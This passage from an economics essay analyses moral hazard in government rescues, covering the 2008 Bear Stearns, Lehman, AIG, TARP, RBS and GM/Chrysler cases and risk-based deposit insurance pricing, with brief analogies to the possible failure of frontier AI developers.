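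Suppose that these fixed costs come to 60, and that each bank saved is worth 5 to society after other costs. The central bank will step in only if more than 12 banks are in trouble, so a bank whose gamble fails will get help if twenty others fail with it, but not if only four do. Each bank therefore has more reason to gamble when the others do. As Farhi and Tirole put it, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," because a careful bank in a reckless industry earns less.

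They quote Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said in the summer of 2007 that "as long as the music is playing, you have to get up and dance". The remark fits their theory, but it fits ordinary competition equally well, since a cautious bank also loses business to bolder rivals when nobody expects a rescue. Both models show a motive for shared risk, but neither measures how much of the risk before 2008 came from it.

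Their preferred answer is to limit short-term borrowing directly, starting with the institutions that the government would be most tempted to save.

Frontier AI developers may end up in the same position without deliberately copying each other, because they depend on similar chips and on the same investors' enthusiasm for AI. If that enthusiasm collapsed, several could run out of money together. Leicht argues that rivals could take over a failed developer's data centres and engineers, but they would be much less able to do so if they were short of money too.

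### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

Expectations of rescue in American banking predate the 2008 crisis. One account, described in a review by the American Action Forum, a think tank, dates them to the trouble at the bank Continental Illinois in 1984. But the 2008 crisis tested them unusually directly, because within six months the authorities rescued one investment bank, refused to rescue another and then rescued an insurer.

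Weinberg's *Support for Specific Institutions* describes the rescue of Bear Stearns, an investment bank with assets of about $400 billion. On 13 March 2008 Bear Stearns warned the Federal Reserve that it would run out of money the next day. The Federal Reserve lent it $12.9 billion through the commercial bank JPMorgan Chase. The loan failed to calm the markets, and on 16 March Bear Stearns agreed to merge with JPMorgan. To make the merger possible, the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to a new company, which bought some $30 billion of Bear Stearns's hard-to-sell assets. JPMorgan lent the other $1 billion or so and agreed to be repaid only after the Federal Reserve.

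Attention soon turned to Lehman Brothers, which had lost heavily on property. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball, 2016) describes a run in the week of 8 September that left the firm with almost no cash by Friday. Over the weekend, officials nearly arranged a sale to the British bank Barclays. The deal collapsed because British regulators first required a vote by Barclays's shareholders, which would have taken a month or two. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 a.m. on Monday 15 September.

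The refusal to rescue large firms lasted one day. On 16 September the Federal Reserve lent to AIG, an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage debts, and the government took 79.9% of the company in return. That afternoon a large money market fund, a type of investment that savers treated almost like cash, announced that it could not repay investors in full because of its losses on Lehman's debt. Investors pulled money out of similar funds, and the Treasury had to guarantee those funds.

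Larger commitments followed in November, when the government agreed to protect Citigroup against unusually large losses on a pool of about $306 billion in assets. Credit under the Federal Reserve's emergency powers peaked that month at $710 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

### Could the Federal Reserve have saved Lehman?

The Federal Reserve normally lends to banks that take deposits. In 2008, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act also let it lend to other firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if it was satisfied with the security for the loan. Its officials say that they could not legally rescue Lehman because it lacked the collateral for a large enough loan.

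Nine days after Lehman's bankruptcy, Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke told Congress in *Economic outlook* (Bernanke, 2008) that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds". He explained that investors had known about Lehman's troubles for some time and had been able to take precautions, but he did not mention a legal obstacle. He first said that Lehman had too little collateral in a speech on 7 October. In April 2010 he gave a broader explanation in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers* (Bernanke, 2010), arguing that the firm had needed new capital and an open-ended guarantee of its debts, and that no agency had the authority to provide either. Later that year he told the official inquiry into the crisis that he regretted not having been more straightforward in 2008.

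Ball argues that the legal explanation is wrong because Lehman had enough collateral for the loans it needed. Lehman owed about $570 billion, of which $115 billion was long-term debt not yet due, so it would have needed to borrow at most $455 billion even if every lender who could demand repayment had done so at once. Ball values its assets at about $570 billion, which would have been ample security. His more realistic estimate is that Lehman needed about $88 billion to keep going for weeks or months, and it had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Federal Reserve lending programme would accept.

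The first calculation depends heavily on what the assets were worth. Ball puts Lehman's net worth between −$2 billion and $13 billion. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply to Ball, cites an estimate by William Cline and Joseph Gagnon of between −$100 billion and −$200 billion, and notes that Lehman had failed for months to find a buyer. At −$100 billion, the assets would have been worth about $470 billion and would barely have covered the worst-case loan. At −$200 billion, they would have fallen $85 billion short. This objection is weaker against the $88 billion loan, but that loan would only have given Lehman more time.

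Tucker thinks that lending to Lehman to buy time would have been wrong if the firm was insolvent. He quotes Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2008 and later said that such a loan would have "financed the exit of some creditors at the expense of others". Tucker goes further and argues that the Federal Reserve can't reasonably be satisfied with today's collateral if it expects to be asked for an unsecured loan tomorrow. He presents this as his own reading of the law, which in 2008 did not explicitly prohibit lending to an insolvent firm.

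Ball has better evidence about the officials' motives. He found that staff had worked extensively on how to help Lehman, but he found no discussion before the bankruptcy of whether section 13(3) forbade it. When the inquiry asked Bernanke how large the supposed collateral shortfall was, he did not provide a figure. The Federal Reserve also refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary use the emergency lending programme, then opened it to the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch from 21 September. Ball concludes that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson made the decision, although he had no legal authority over the loan. Critics had attacked Paulson over Bear Stearns, and he said he could not be "Mr. Bailout".

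There is some evidence on the other side. In his memoir, Bernanke recalls Geithner saying over that weekend that they "would only be lending into an unstoppable run". A memoir is weak evidence in a dispute about its author's conduct, but the worry was reasonable, since the first loan to Bear Stearns had not stopped the run on it. The Federal Reserve probably had the power to lend to Lehman, but it is much less certain that a loan would have saved the firm.

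### Did refusing Lehman make later refusals more believable?

Lehman's creditors lost money, which might have taught others to be careful. But the government's refusal to rescue Lehman would build credibility only if investors believed that the government knew how much damage a collapse would do and accepted it. None of the explanations for the decision supports that belief.

If the law prevented a rescue, the episode is weak evidence of the government's willingness to refuse one. A legal ban may not hold a government to its promise, because legislators face time inconsistency too. Congress first voted down a $700 billion rescue fund for the financial system, then approved it after share prices collapsed.

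If Treasury Secretary Paulson refused to rescue Lehman because bailouts were unpopular, then voters' anger can deter a rescue. But he supported the loan to AIG a day later, once the damage was visible.

Ball also finds that officials underestimated the damage Lehman's bankruptcy would do. In the earlier example, they may have thought a collapse would cost 200 when it would cost 500. A government that believed this would need no special resolve to refuse help, and it would not repeat the mistake. This explanation is the most discouraging for anyone hoping to build a reputation for restraint, because both officials and investors learned from the refusal how expensive refusals are.

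The Heritage Foundation's *Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy and the Financial Crisis* argues that the rescue of Bear Stearns led investors to expect the same for Lehman, and that rescuing one firm but not the other did more harm than the bankruptcy alone would have. This is hard to prove, but the money market fund's losses show that at least one large investor had not taken the precautions Bernanke described. To outsiders, a government that rescues one firm and refuses a similar one six months later looks much like one practising constructive ambiguity.

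Not every later rescue can be blamed on the refusal to save Lehman. Money and Banking cites an estimate that by the end of July 2008 the American financial system was already short of more than $900 billion in capital, and Lehman was not among the ten firms contributing most to the shortage. On this view, saving Lehman would only have postponed the panic, and the government would have had to rescue the others anyway. The refusal would then have done less harm than it seemed to, but that doesn't make the government's next promise not to rescue more believable.

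The day after Lehman failed, Bernanke told colleagues that the ideal answer to moral hazard was a structure, set up before a crisis, that made clear when and on what terms the government would step in. American Banker found the remark in records the Federal Reserve later released.

### What investors expected after the 2010 reforms

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve can no longer use section 13(3) for a loan designed to save one firm. It must lend through a programme open to many firms, with the Treasury secretary's approval, and cannot lend to insolvent ones. The act also created a procedure for winding down large financial firms at their creditors' expense.

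Interest rates are one way to tell whether investors took this seriously. Investors who expect the state to repay them will lend to a risky bank cheaply, and the interest the bank saves is its too-big-to-fail funding advantage. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimates that, for the same risk of insolvency, the interest the largest American banks paid professional investors above the safe rate was roughly 170% higher after the crisis than before it. The data run from 2001 to 2022, according to the Australian National University. A bank that used to pay half a percentage point above the safe rate would now pay about 1.35 points, which adds $850 million a year on $100 billion of debt.

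This is strong evidence that investors think a bailout is less likely than they did before 2008. It conflicts with the view that the rescues led everyone to expect more of them. Hett and Schmidt's finding that investors stopped paying attention to risk concerns the crisis itself, so both results could be right if the reforms later reversed the expectations that the rescues had created.

The 170% figure is consistent with a wide range of remaining expectations of rescue. If the extra interest is proportional to the chance that lenders will *not* be rescued, and nothing else has changed, that chance must have become 2.7 times as large. Rescue expectations could have fallen from 80% to 46%, or from 70% to 19%, and the rise in borrowing costs would be the same. The data end before the rescue of depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, which was far smaller than the banks in the study.

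EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note based on a 2020 draft of the study, reports that the hope of a bailout no longer led the largest banks to expand rapidly on cheap debt. It leaves open whether governments would have the resolve to impose losses on creditors when one of these banks was close to failing. They would need less resolve if the reforms have made winding down a giant bank cost the public less than rescuing it, because refusing help would then be the better choice at the time. Otherwise, officials would face the same decision as in September 2008, knowing what happened then.

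## What did the rescues of 2008–2009 demand in return?

A government that cannot credibly refuse a rescue may still be able to make it painful. In the earlier example, a bank's owners gain 10 from a risky strategy that fails one time in ten, and failure costs them 200 without a rescue or 40 with one. Suppose the government now takes most of their shares in return for its help, which raises their loss in a rescue from 40 to 120. If *p* is again the chance of rescue, their expected loss becomes

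0.1 × [200(1 − *p*) + 120*p*] = 20 − 8*p*.

Even when rescue is certain, the expected loss of 12 exceeds the gain of 10. Unlike ambiguity, harsh terms can therefore deter the owners of a bank that everybody knows the government will save.

But those terms deter the owners only if the owners expect them. Let *q* be the chance that a rescue costs them 120 rather than 40. If rescue is certain, their expected loss is 4 + 8*q*, and the strategy stops being profitable only when *q* exceeds 0.75. Some doubt about the rescue lowers that threshold. At *p* = 0.7, it is about 0.21. A government might therefore get more from the two remedies together than from either alone.

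### Preferred shares and warrants

Most American banks got mild terms. Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) in October 2008, and by the end of 2009 its main scheme for banks had put $205 billion into 707 institutions. In return, a typical bank gave the Treasury preferred shares, which paid a dividend of 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, before ordinary shareholders received anything. Listed banks also gave the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a price set in advance. The warrants covered shares worth 15% of the Treasury's investment. A listed bank that took $10 billion would pay $500 million a year at first and hand over warrants on $1.5 billion of its shares.

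Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, compare this with what a private investor obtained. In September 2008, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs in return for a 10% dividend and warrants covering the full $5 billion. On those terms, the bank that took $10 billion would have paid $1 billion a year and issued warrants on $10 billion of its shares.

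The Treasury asked for less because it wanted all the largest banks to take part, including those that did not need the money. It pressed nine of them to sign up together. Healthy banks objected to any limit on their dividends, so the Treasury settled for freezing dividends at their existing level, which let banks keep paying shareholders while they held public money.

By November 2013 the Treasury expected to gain about $16 billion on the scheme. This does not show that the terms were tough, because a lender can make money on a cheap loan if the borrower recovers. Buffett's deal suggests that private investors would have charged much more for the same risk.

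### The stakes in AIG and RBS

AIG's shareholders fared much worse. The Federal Reserve's first loan, of up to $85 billion, carried an interest rate 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to one another, and the government took 79.9% of the company. Issuing new shares to the state shrank the existing owners' portion, an effect called equity dilution. Somebody who had owned 10% of AIG was left with about 2%.

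The government also replaced AIG's chief executive. It removed Robert Willumstad the day after the rescue and named Edward Liddy, a former head of the insurer Allstate, to succeed him, according to Insurance Journal's *Timeline of U.S. Government’s Rescue, Sale of AIG* (2012). Willumstad had held the job for only three months, so his removal did little to punish the people who had made the worst decisions.

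In November 2008 the Federal Reserve softened some of the terms, cutting the interest margin to 3 points and extending the loan from two years to five. By then the high rate was draining money from a weak company that the government mostly owned. Harsh terms can therefore be time-inconsistent, like a promise not to rescue, because a government that depends on the firm's recovery has a reason to relax them. The dilution of existing shareholders lasted longer, and the government's stake reached 92% in January 2011.

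The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* puts the government's overall cash gain from the rescue at about $23.1 billion, although the TARP part lost $12.5 billion. Neither figure accounts for the risk taxpayers bore. Much of the money passed quickly through AIG to the banks and other firms on the other side of its trades, which might not have been paid in full if AIG had gone bankrupt. Those firms learned that they could rely on the state, even though the rescue gave AIG's shareholders a reason to be careful next time.

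Starr International, a large AIG shareholder that belonged to the company's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued over the lost shares. The trial court agreed that the government had acted unlawfully but awarded no damages, and in 2017 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed. The government kept its gains after years of litigation. Owners will be more certain that a rescue will dilute their shares if the law clearly allows it.

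In Britain, the government gave shareholders in the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) a chance to avoid dilution. In autumn 2008 they had the first right to buy £15 billion of new shares, and the government agreed to buy whatever they left. They bought 0.24% of the shares, which left the state with about 58% of the bank. Further support raised the state's total investment to £45.5 billion and its economic interest, meaning its claim on the bank's value, to 84%. The European Commission, which polices state aid, also made RBS sell its insurance business and more than 300 branches.

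The chief executive, Fred Goodwin, left in 2008 with a pension of about £700,000 a year. After a public outcry he agreed to give up roughly half of it, one of the few cases from the crisis in which a senior banker handed back a large sum. The state sold its last shares in 2025 and recovered about £10 billion less than it had invested.

### Chrysler and General Motors

General Motors (GM) and Chrysler were running out of cash by late 2008 as car sales collapsed. After the Senate blocked a separate rescue, President George W. Bush's administration used TARP to lend $13.4 billion to GM and $4 billion to Chrysler. Each company had until 17 February 2009 to submit a viability plan showing how it could survive without continuing public support. The loans' targets for each company included exchanging two-thirds of its unsecured debt for shares and bringing its labour costs into line with those at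 Japanese carmakers' American factories.

In their plans, GM asked for up to $16.6 billion more and Chrysler for another $5 billion. On 30 March President Barack Obama rejected both plans. His advisers found GM's forecasts too hopeful. The company had been losing about 0.7 percentage points of market share a year for three decades, but it assumed it would lose only 0.3 points a year. They thought Chrysler was too small to survive alone.

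The government gave GM 60 days to produce a tougher plan and Chrysler 30 days to agree on a partnership with the Italian carmaker Fiat. It also asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. Wagoner had run GM since 2000, so he, unlike the executive removed at AIG, had been in charge during much of the decline.

Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on 30 April, after some of its lenders rejected the government's offer. Its owners, the investment firm Cerberus and the carmaker Daimler, lost their stakes. Lenders with $6.9 billion of loans secured on Chrysler's assets received $2 billion, or 29 cents on the dollar. A trust that paid for retired workers' health care gave up a claim of about $10 billion in exchange for a $4.6 billion promissory note and a majority of the shares in the new company. Fiat received an initial 20% of the shares in return for technology and management, not cash.

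Some lenders complained that the trust had done better than they had, although secured lenders normally come first in a bankruptcy. The government's defenders replied that the lenders would have received less if Chrysler had closed, and that the new company needed its workers' cooperation. The lenders probably gained from the rescue, but investors who expect the state to favour other claimants will charge more for their loans or refuse to lend.

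GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and its shareholders lost their entire investment. Holders of about $27 billion of its bonds received 10% of the new company and warrants to buy more. The US government took about 61%, the Canadian and Ontario governments nearly 12%, and the retired workers' health trust 17.5%. GM closed factories and planned to cut its dealer network by about 40%, and workers at both GM and Chrysler accepted less generous terms.

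People injured in GM cars before the sale also lost out. They had to claim against what remained of the old company, alongside its other creditors, while the new company operated largely free of those debts. A similar rescue after an AI accident could save the developer's business and leave the victims with only part of what the developer owed them.

The main businesses of GM and Chrysler each left bankruptcy in about six weeks. The Treasury put roughly $80 billion into the auto industry, including GMAC, a finance company that lent to car buyers and later became Ally Financial. By the end of 2014 it had recovered about $70 billion. It lost more than $10 billion on GM and about $1.3 billion on Chrysler, and made around $2.4 billion on GMAC.

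### Why carmakers faced harsher terms than banks

| Firm | Old owners' share afterwards | Chief executive | Main lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical TARP bank | Nearly all | Stayed | Repaid |
| Citigroup | About a quarter | Stayed | Repaid |
| AIG | 20%, later 8% | Replaced | Repaid |
| RBS | 42%, later 16% of the bank's value | Replaced | Repaid |
| Chrysler | None | Replaced | Large losses |
| GM | None | Replaced | Large losses |

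The carmakers were the only firms in the table whose main lenders took large losses, most likely because the government could let a carmaker go bankrupt. Bankruptcy might make car buyers hesitate, so the government promised to stand behind GM's and Chrysler's warranties, but a carmaker has no depositors who can all withdraw their money in a day. Losses for one large bank's lenders could have set off runs on other banks, as Lehman's failure had. Bankruptcy also gave officials a legal way to impose losses on the carmakers' lenders.

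The banks' terms were mild partly because the Treasury wanted healthy banks to join, but that does not explain why the government let Citigroup's chief executive, Vikram Pandit, keep his job. Like GM, Citigroup needed special help beyond the general scheme. Its old shareholders were left with only about a quarter of the company, because the government took about a third and other investors exchanged preferred shares for ordinary ones. Pandit had been in charge for less than a year when the trouble became acute, but that alone does not explain why he stayed, since Willumstad lost his job at AIG after an even shorter time.

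The two industries also had different problems. GM had been declining for decades, and without a reorganisation it would probably have lost any further money it was given. Officials could at least hope that the banks' losses were partly due to panic and would shrink as markets recovered.

Harsh terms are therefore easiest to impose on firms whose bankruptcy a government could tolerate. Constructive ambiguity is also less effective for firms the government feels it must save, but conditions can still impose losses on those firms' shareholders. AIG's shareholders lost most of their company even though officials were desperate to save it. Imposing losses on such a firm's lenders is much harder. An AI developer that could keep its data centres running and its engineers at work through a bankruptcy would be closer to GM's position than to Citigroup's.

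### Pay limits and clawbacks

Owners do not usually run large companies, so the 2009 terms also covered executives' pay. Congress had included some limits in the original TARP law and tightened them in February 2009 after a series of reports about bonuses. The investment bank Merrill Lynch, for example, had paid $3.6 billion in bonuses for 2008 despite losing more than $15 billion in the last quarter alone.

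The new law limited bonuses for top staff to a third of their total pay and required that they be paid in shares that could not be sold immediately. It banned special payments to departing executives and required clawbacks, which let a firm take back a bonus if the figures behind it later proved materially wrong. Kenneth Feinberg, the Treasury's Special Master, set the pay of the 25 highest-paid employees at each of the seven companies with the largest or most unusual rescues.

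The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011) reports that total pay for these employees fell by an average of 54.8% between 2008 and 2009, with cuts by company ranging from about 20% at GM to 86% at GMAC. Feinberg generally limited cash pay to $500,000 and required much of the rest to be in shares that employees could turn into cash only over several years. Yet basic cash salaries rose for 101 of the 123 employees whose pay he set outside AIG, because they had previously received most of their cash as bonuses.

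The panel pointed out that paying people in shares, which is meant to make them care about the company's future, can encourage gambling at a company close to collapse. If the shares are worth very little, an executive has almost nothing more to lose on a bad bet and might make a fortune on a good one.

The government's review of past pay recovered no money. Congress told the Treasury to review payments that companies made to top employees between first receiving TARP money and 17 February 2009. Feinberg contacted 419 companies, of which 240 had paid nobody more than $500,000 a year. The other 179 had paid $2.3 billion during the period. He classed $1.7 billion of this as "disfavored" but did not try to recover any of it, saying that the payments had been legal at the time and that most of the companies had already repaid the government. In any case, the law only let him negotiate.

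The permanent clawback rule was also narrow, covering only bonuses based on inaccurate figures. A banker whose reckless loans made real profits in one year and ruinous losses two years later could keep the first year's bonus. Feinberg suggested that companies voluntarily let their boards cancel pending pay in a crisis. Of the seventeen firms that had made most of the disfavored payments, only Goldman Sachs had publicly adopted such a policy by February 2011.

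The pay limits also became less strict. Insurance Journal's *Treasury Pay Czar Allowed Excessive Pay at Bailed-Out AIG, GM* (2013) describes an audit by TARP's inspector general, which found that Feinberg's successor approved all 18 pay rises that AIG, GM and Ally requested in 2012. Treasury officials rejected the criticism in *Treasury Response to SIGTARP Draft Audit Report* (2013) and maintained that they had limited excessive pay.

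The Special Master had to restrain pay while helping the companies keep the people who might earn back the taxpayers' money. The government had a similar conflict over the interest rate AIG paid, because as the firm's main shareholder it had good reasons to be lenient.

### Did the terms change what banks did?

Bankers disliked the pay limits. By the end of 2009 banks had repaid $70.7 billion of the main scheme's money, and five of the nine original large banks had left it by June. Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, found that banks whose chief executives had earned a lot in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. Bayazitova and Shivdasani (2012), in *Assessing TARP*, concluded that concern about pay led some banks to reject the money and others to give it back.

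Little of the discipline lasted at Bank of America after repayment. Once the bank had left the Special Master's control, it stopped paying salaries in shares and raised cash pay for several senior executives. The early exits probably did not weaken the system much, since Wilson and Wu found that the banks leaving first had better capital and fewer bad loans. But if a condition ends on repayment, firms can escape it by repaying, and the strongest firms can do so soonest.

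The terms were also supposed to discourage excessive risk. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) examined 521 listed financial institutions, leaving out 17 of the largest. Of the 521, 416 applied for money and the government approved 329. The paper compared approved banks with similar rejected ones before and after the scheme began. Approval rates for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points more at banks approved for aid than at rejected banks. The approved banks also moved into riskier business loans and securities. Their capital improved, but their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4% relative to the rejected banks.

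Regulators could easily miss the change because the main capital ratios gave safe and risky mortgages the same weight. Banks could therefore look safer on the official measure while becoming more likely to fail. An AI developer whose support depended on a few safety scores might likewise improve those scores while taking more risk in areas that nobody measured.

Fifty-one banks won approval but did not take the money, so they escaped the pay limits and the dividend freeze. Duchin and Sosyura found that risk rose about as much at these banks as at those that took the money. This suggests that the terms did little to restrain risk, and that the money mattered less than the approval, which may have led bankers to expect that the government would protect them again.

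The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The government did not approve banks at random, and it may have favoured those that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura addressed this by using banks' local connections to politicians on the House finance committees, which affected a bank's chances of approval, and got similar results. Part of the gap also arose because rejected banks cut back on risky mortgages, which is still consistent with moral hazard, since a rejected bank had less reason to expect help later.

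Black and Hazelwood, in *The Effect of TARP on Bank Risk-Taking*, found more mixed results in new business loans at 37 TARP banks and 44 others. They used the banks' own risk ratings of the loans, from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (most doubtful). The average rating across all TARP banks started at about 3.4. It rose by 0.079 at large TARP banks relative to other large banks, but fell by 0.087 at small TARP banks. The sample included only seven small TARP banks, however, and the fall almost vanished when Black and Hazelwood matched them with similar banks.

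The rise at the large banks was small, and moral hazard is only one possible cause. Politicians were also urging banks to lend more during a recession, when many borrowers had become riskier. But the large TARP banks' total business lending fell compared with other large banks' lending, while they charged over half a percentage point more interest on new loans. Black and Hazelwood read this as a sign of moral hazard, though they accept that lending might have fallen further without the rescue.

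These studies are much better evidence about mild terms than about harsh ones. The owners of most TARP banks kept nearly all their shares, so their losses were closer to the example's 40 than to its 120. Bankers who watched the scheme may also have concluded that *q*, the chance of harsh terms, was low for firms like theirs.

### Harsh terms can make firms ask too late

The main objection to a painful rescue is that firms will put off asking for one. The stigma that worried Goodhart and Lastra makes firms delay even when a loan is cheap, and the prospect of losing shares or jobs would add to their reluctance. Calomiris and Khan note that stricter pay limits made banks more reluctant to apply to TARP.

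Some of this reluctance was useful. Boston College describes a study suggesting that the pay rules deterred banks that did not really need the money. Banks that refused it later lent just as much as those that accepted, and had equally strong capital. The study also found that executive turnover was higher at the banks that took the money, so the people deciding whether to apply had personal reasons to hesitate.

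Hesitation is more dangerous at a firm that does need help. Wagoner told Congress in late 2008 that bankruptcy was not a realistic option for GM, because customers would not buy cars from a bankrupt company. The fear was reasonable, but it was also convenient for a chief executive and shareholders who stood to lose everything in a bankruptcy.

The owners of a troubled bank can have a strong incentive to delay asking for help. Suppose they will lose 120 if they ask now. If they wait, there is a 30% chance that the bank recovers and they lose nothing; otherwise, the government rescues it later on the same terms. Waiting costs them 0.7 × 120 = 84 on average, so they wait, even if the delay makes the eventual failure far more expensive for everyone else.

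A government could respond by making late rescues harsher, much as Goodhart and Lastra would raise the interest rate on emergency loans over time. If a late rescue cost the owners 180, waiting would cost them 126 on average, so they would ask for help at once. But this works only when recovery is fairly unlikely. With a 50% chance of recovery, waiting costs the owners at most 100 on average, even if a late rescue takes the full 200 they have to lose. They will still wait unless someone else has the power to step in before they ask.

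## Can the price of protection follow a bank's risk?

The owners of a troubled bank may prefer to delay asking for help, but since 1991 American law has required regulators to restrict a bank once its capital falls below a set level. The same law also required the government's deposit insurer to charge riskier banks more. Until then, careful and reckless banks had paid the same rate.

### Why a flat premium rewards risk

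Deposit insurance is a rescue that governments promise openly. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays a failed bank's customers up to $250,000 each from a fund that banks pay into. Insured customers have no reason to ask what the bank does with their money, so a risky bank can borrow from them as cheaply as a safe one.

Consider a bank with assets of 100 that owes insured depositors 90. It has three possible investments, each with two equally likely results.

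| Investment | Value of assets in a year | Owners' average return | Insurer's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 105 or 95 | 10 | 0 |
| Risky | 130 or 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Risky and wasteful | 125 or 65 | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The risky investment is worth no more on average than the safe one, but it doubles the owners' return because the insurer bears any loss below 90. A flat premium of 2 would not change their choice, since they would pay it either way. They would even prefer the wasteful investment, which destroys 5 of value on average, to the safe one. If the premium equalled the insurer's average payment, the owners would be left with 10 from either the safe or the risky investment and 5 from the wasteful one, so they would gain nothing by gambling.

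Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, worked out how to calculate such a premium. If the bank's assets are worth *V* and it owes depositors *D*, the insurer pays *D* − *V* when *V* is less than *D*, and otherwise nothing. A put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price, pays out in the same way. In effect, the owners can sell the bank's assets to the insurer for *D*, however little they are worth. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains that Merton could therefore use the standard Black–Scholes formula for pricing options. For one year's cover, with *D* measured in today's money, the fair premium is

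*D* × N(−*d*₂) − *V* × N(−*d*₁),

where *d*₁ = [ln(*V*/*D*) + *σ*²/2]/*σ* and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*. N is the cumulative normal distribution, and *σ* is the volatility of the assets, or how much their value tends to vary over a year.

Take a bank with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of insured deposits. If the volatility of its assets is 3%, the fair premium is about $2 million, or 0.3 basis points of deposits. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.) If volatility is 6%, the fair premium is about $216 million, or 23 basis points. Doubling the volatility therefore makes the guarantee roughly ninety times as valuable. More capital lowers the premium. If the bank has only $88 billion of deposits and volatility is still 6%, the fair premium falls to about 4 basis points.

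An insurer can't observe volatility directly. Bankers know more about their loans than the insurer does, and they can buy riskier assets the day after it sets the premium. Regulators therefore use rougher signs of risk.

### Ratings and premiums

The 1991 law followed the collapse of hundreds of American savings institutions, many of which had stayed open while insolvent and gambled with insured deposits. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. From 1993 the FDIC set premiums with a nine-cell grid that combined three levels of capital with three groups of supervisory ratings. It replaced the grid with four risk categories in 2007.

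A supervisory rating is a regulator's confidential grade of how soundly a bank is run. The American system is called CAMELS, after the six things examiners grade: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity, and sensitivity to market risk such as changes in interest rates. As the Federal Reserve explains, examiners grade each part and the bank as a whole from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). They use judgment to set the overall grade rather than averaging the parts, so they can give a bank a failing overall grade for one serious weakness.

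For most small banks, the FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) introduced a statistical model that uses a bank's accounts to estimate its chance of failing within three years. The bank's CAMELS rating then limits how low or high the premium can go. Large banks have a separate scorecard. The FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022) raised all the basic rates by 2 basis points from 2023, which set the current ranges for established small banks.

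| Overall CAMELS rating | Basic annual premium (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 to 18 |
| 3 | 8 to 32 |
| 4 or 5 | 18 to 32 |

The FDIC charges these rates on roughly everything a bank owes, so a bank with $10 billion of liabilities pays between $5 million and $32 million a year. The riskiest bank pays about six times as much as the safest, whereas doubling volatility multiplied the fair premium by ninety in the example based on Merton's formula. Real banks differ from the example, but the gap suggests that the riskiest ones still receive a subsidy. A regulator has some reason to tolerate this, because a fair premium could drain capital from a bank that badly needs it, much as AIG's first interest rate did.

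### Ten years of free insurance

For about a decade from 1996, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing for deposit insurance. The insurance fund had recovered from the earlier failures, and a 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging banks with good capital and good ratings as long as the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. A bank could take more risk without paying anything, provided it kept its good capital and ratings, and a new bank could collect insured deposits without ever having contributed to the fund.

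Congress had treated premiums as a way to fill the fund, so it saw no need to collect them when the fund was full. But if premiums are meant to make banks careful, they matter most in good years, when bankers are choosing the loans that will later go bad. The Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005 removed the restriction on collecting premiums when the fund was full, and the FDIC's implementing rule (2006) set new risk-based rates from January 2007. The financial crisis began that summer. By the end of 2009 the fund was about $21 billion in deficit, and the FDIC had to raise money from banks when they could least afford it.

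The size of the insurance fund still influences the price. According to regreport.info's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025), the fund reached 1.36% of insured deposits in June 2025, just above the legal minimum of 1.35%. A year later the FDIC proposed cutting the basic rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the FDIC's chairman cited the fund's recovery to justify the cuts, and that the full proposal would reduce the industry's premiums by $4 billion. The Kansas City Fed puts the lowest small-bank rate under the plan at 3 basis points, so insurance would not become free again.

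The proposal also contains two small discounts for conduct that the FDIC can test. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says that a large bank would save half a basis point by showing that it can quickly assemble the information a buyer would need if it failed. The bank would have to show this in a trial run, which is harder to fake than a written plan. It would save another half a basis point by agreeing to give the FDIC temporary access to certain data and systems. On $100 billion of liabilities, the two discounts would be worth $10 million a year.

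### Limits that tighten as capital falls

Premiums leave the bank free to choose its risks. Prompt corrective action, another part of the 1991 law, restricts that choice as the bank's capital falls. Its stated purpose in the U.S. Code is to resolve banks' problems at the lowest long-term cost to the insurance fund. Regulators measure capital in several ways, the simplest of which is as a share of the bank's total assets.

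| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special limits |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 3% to 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators can make it raise capital, sell itself or replace managers |
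| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulators must normally close it within 90 days |

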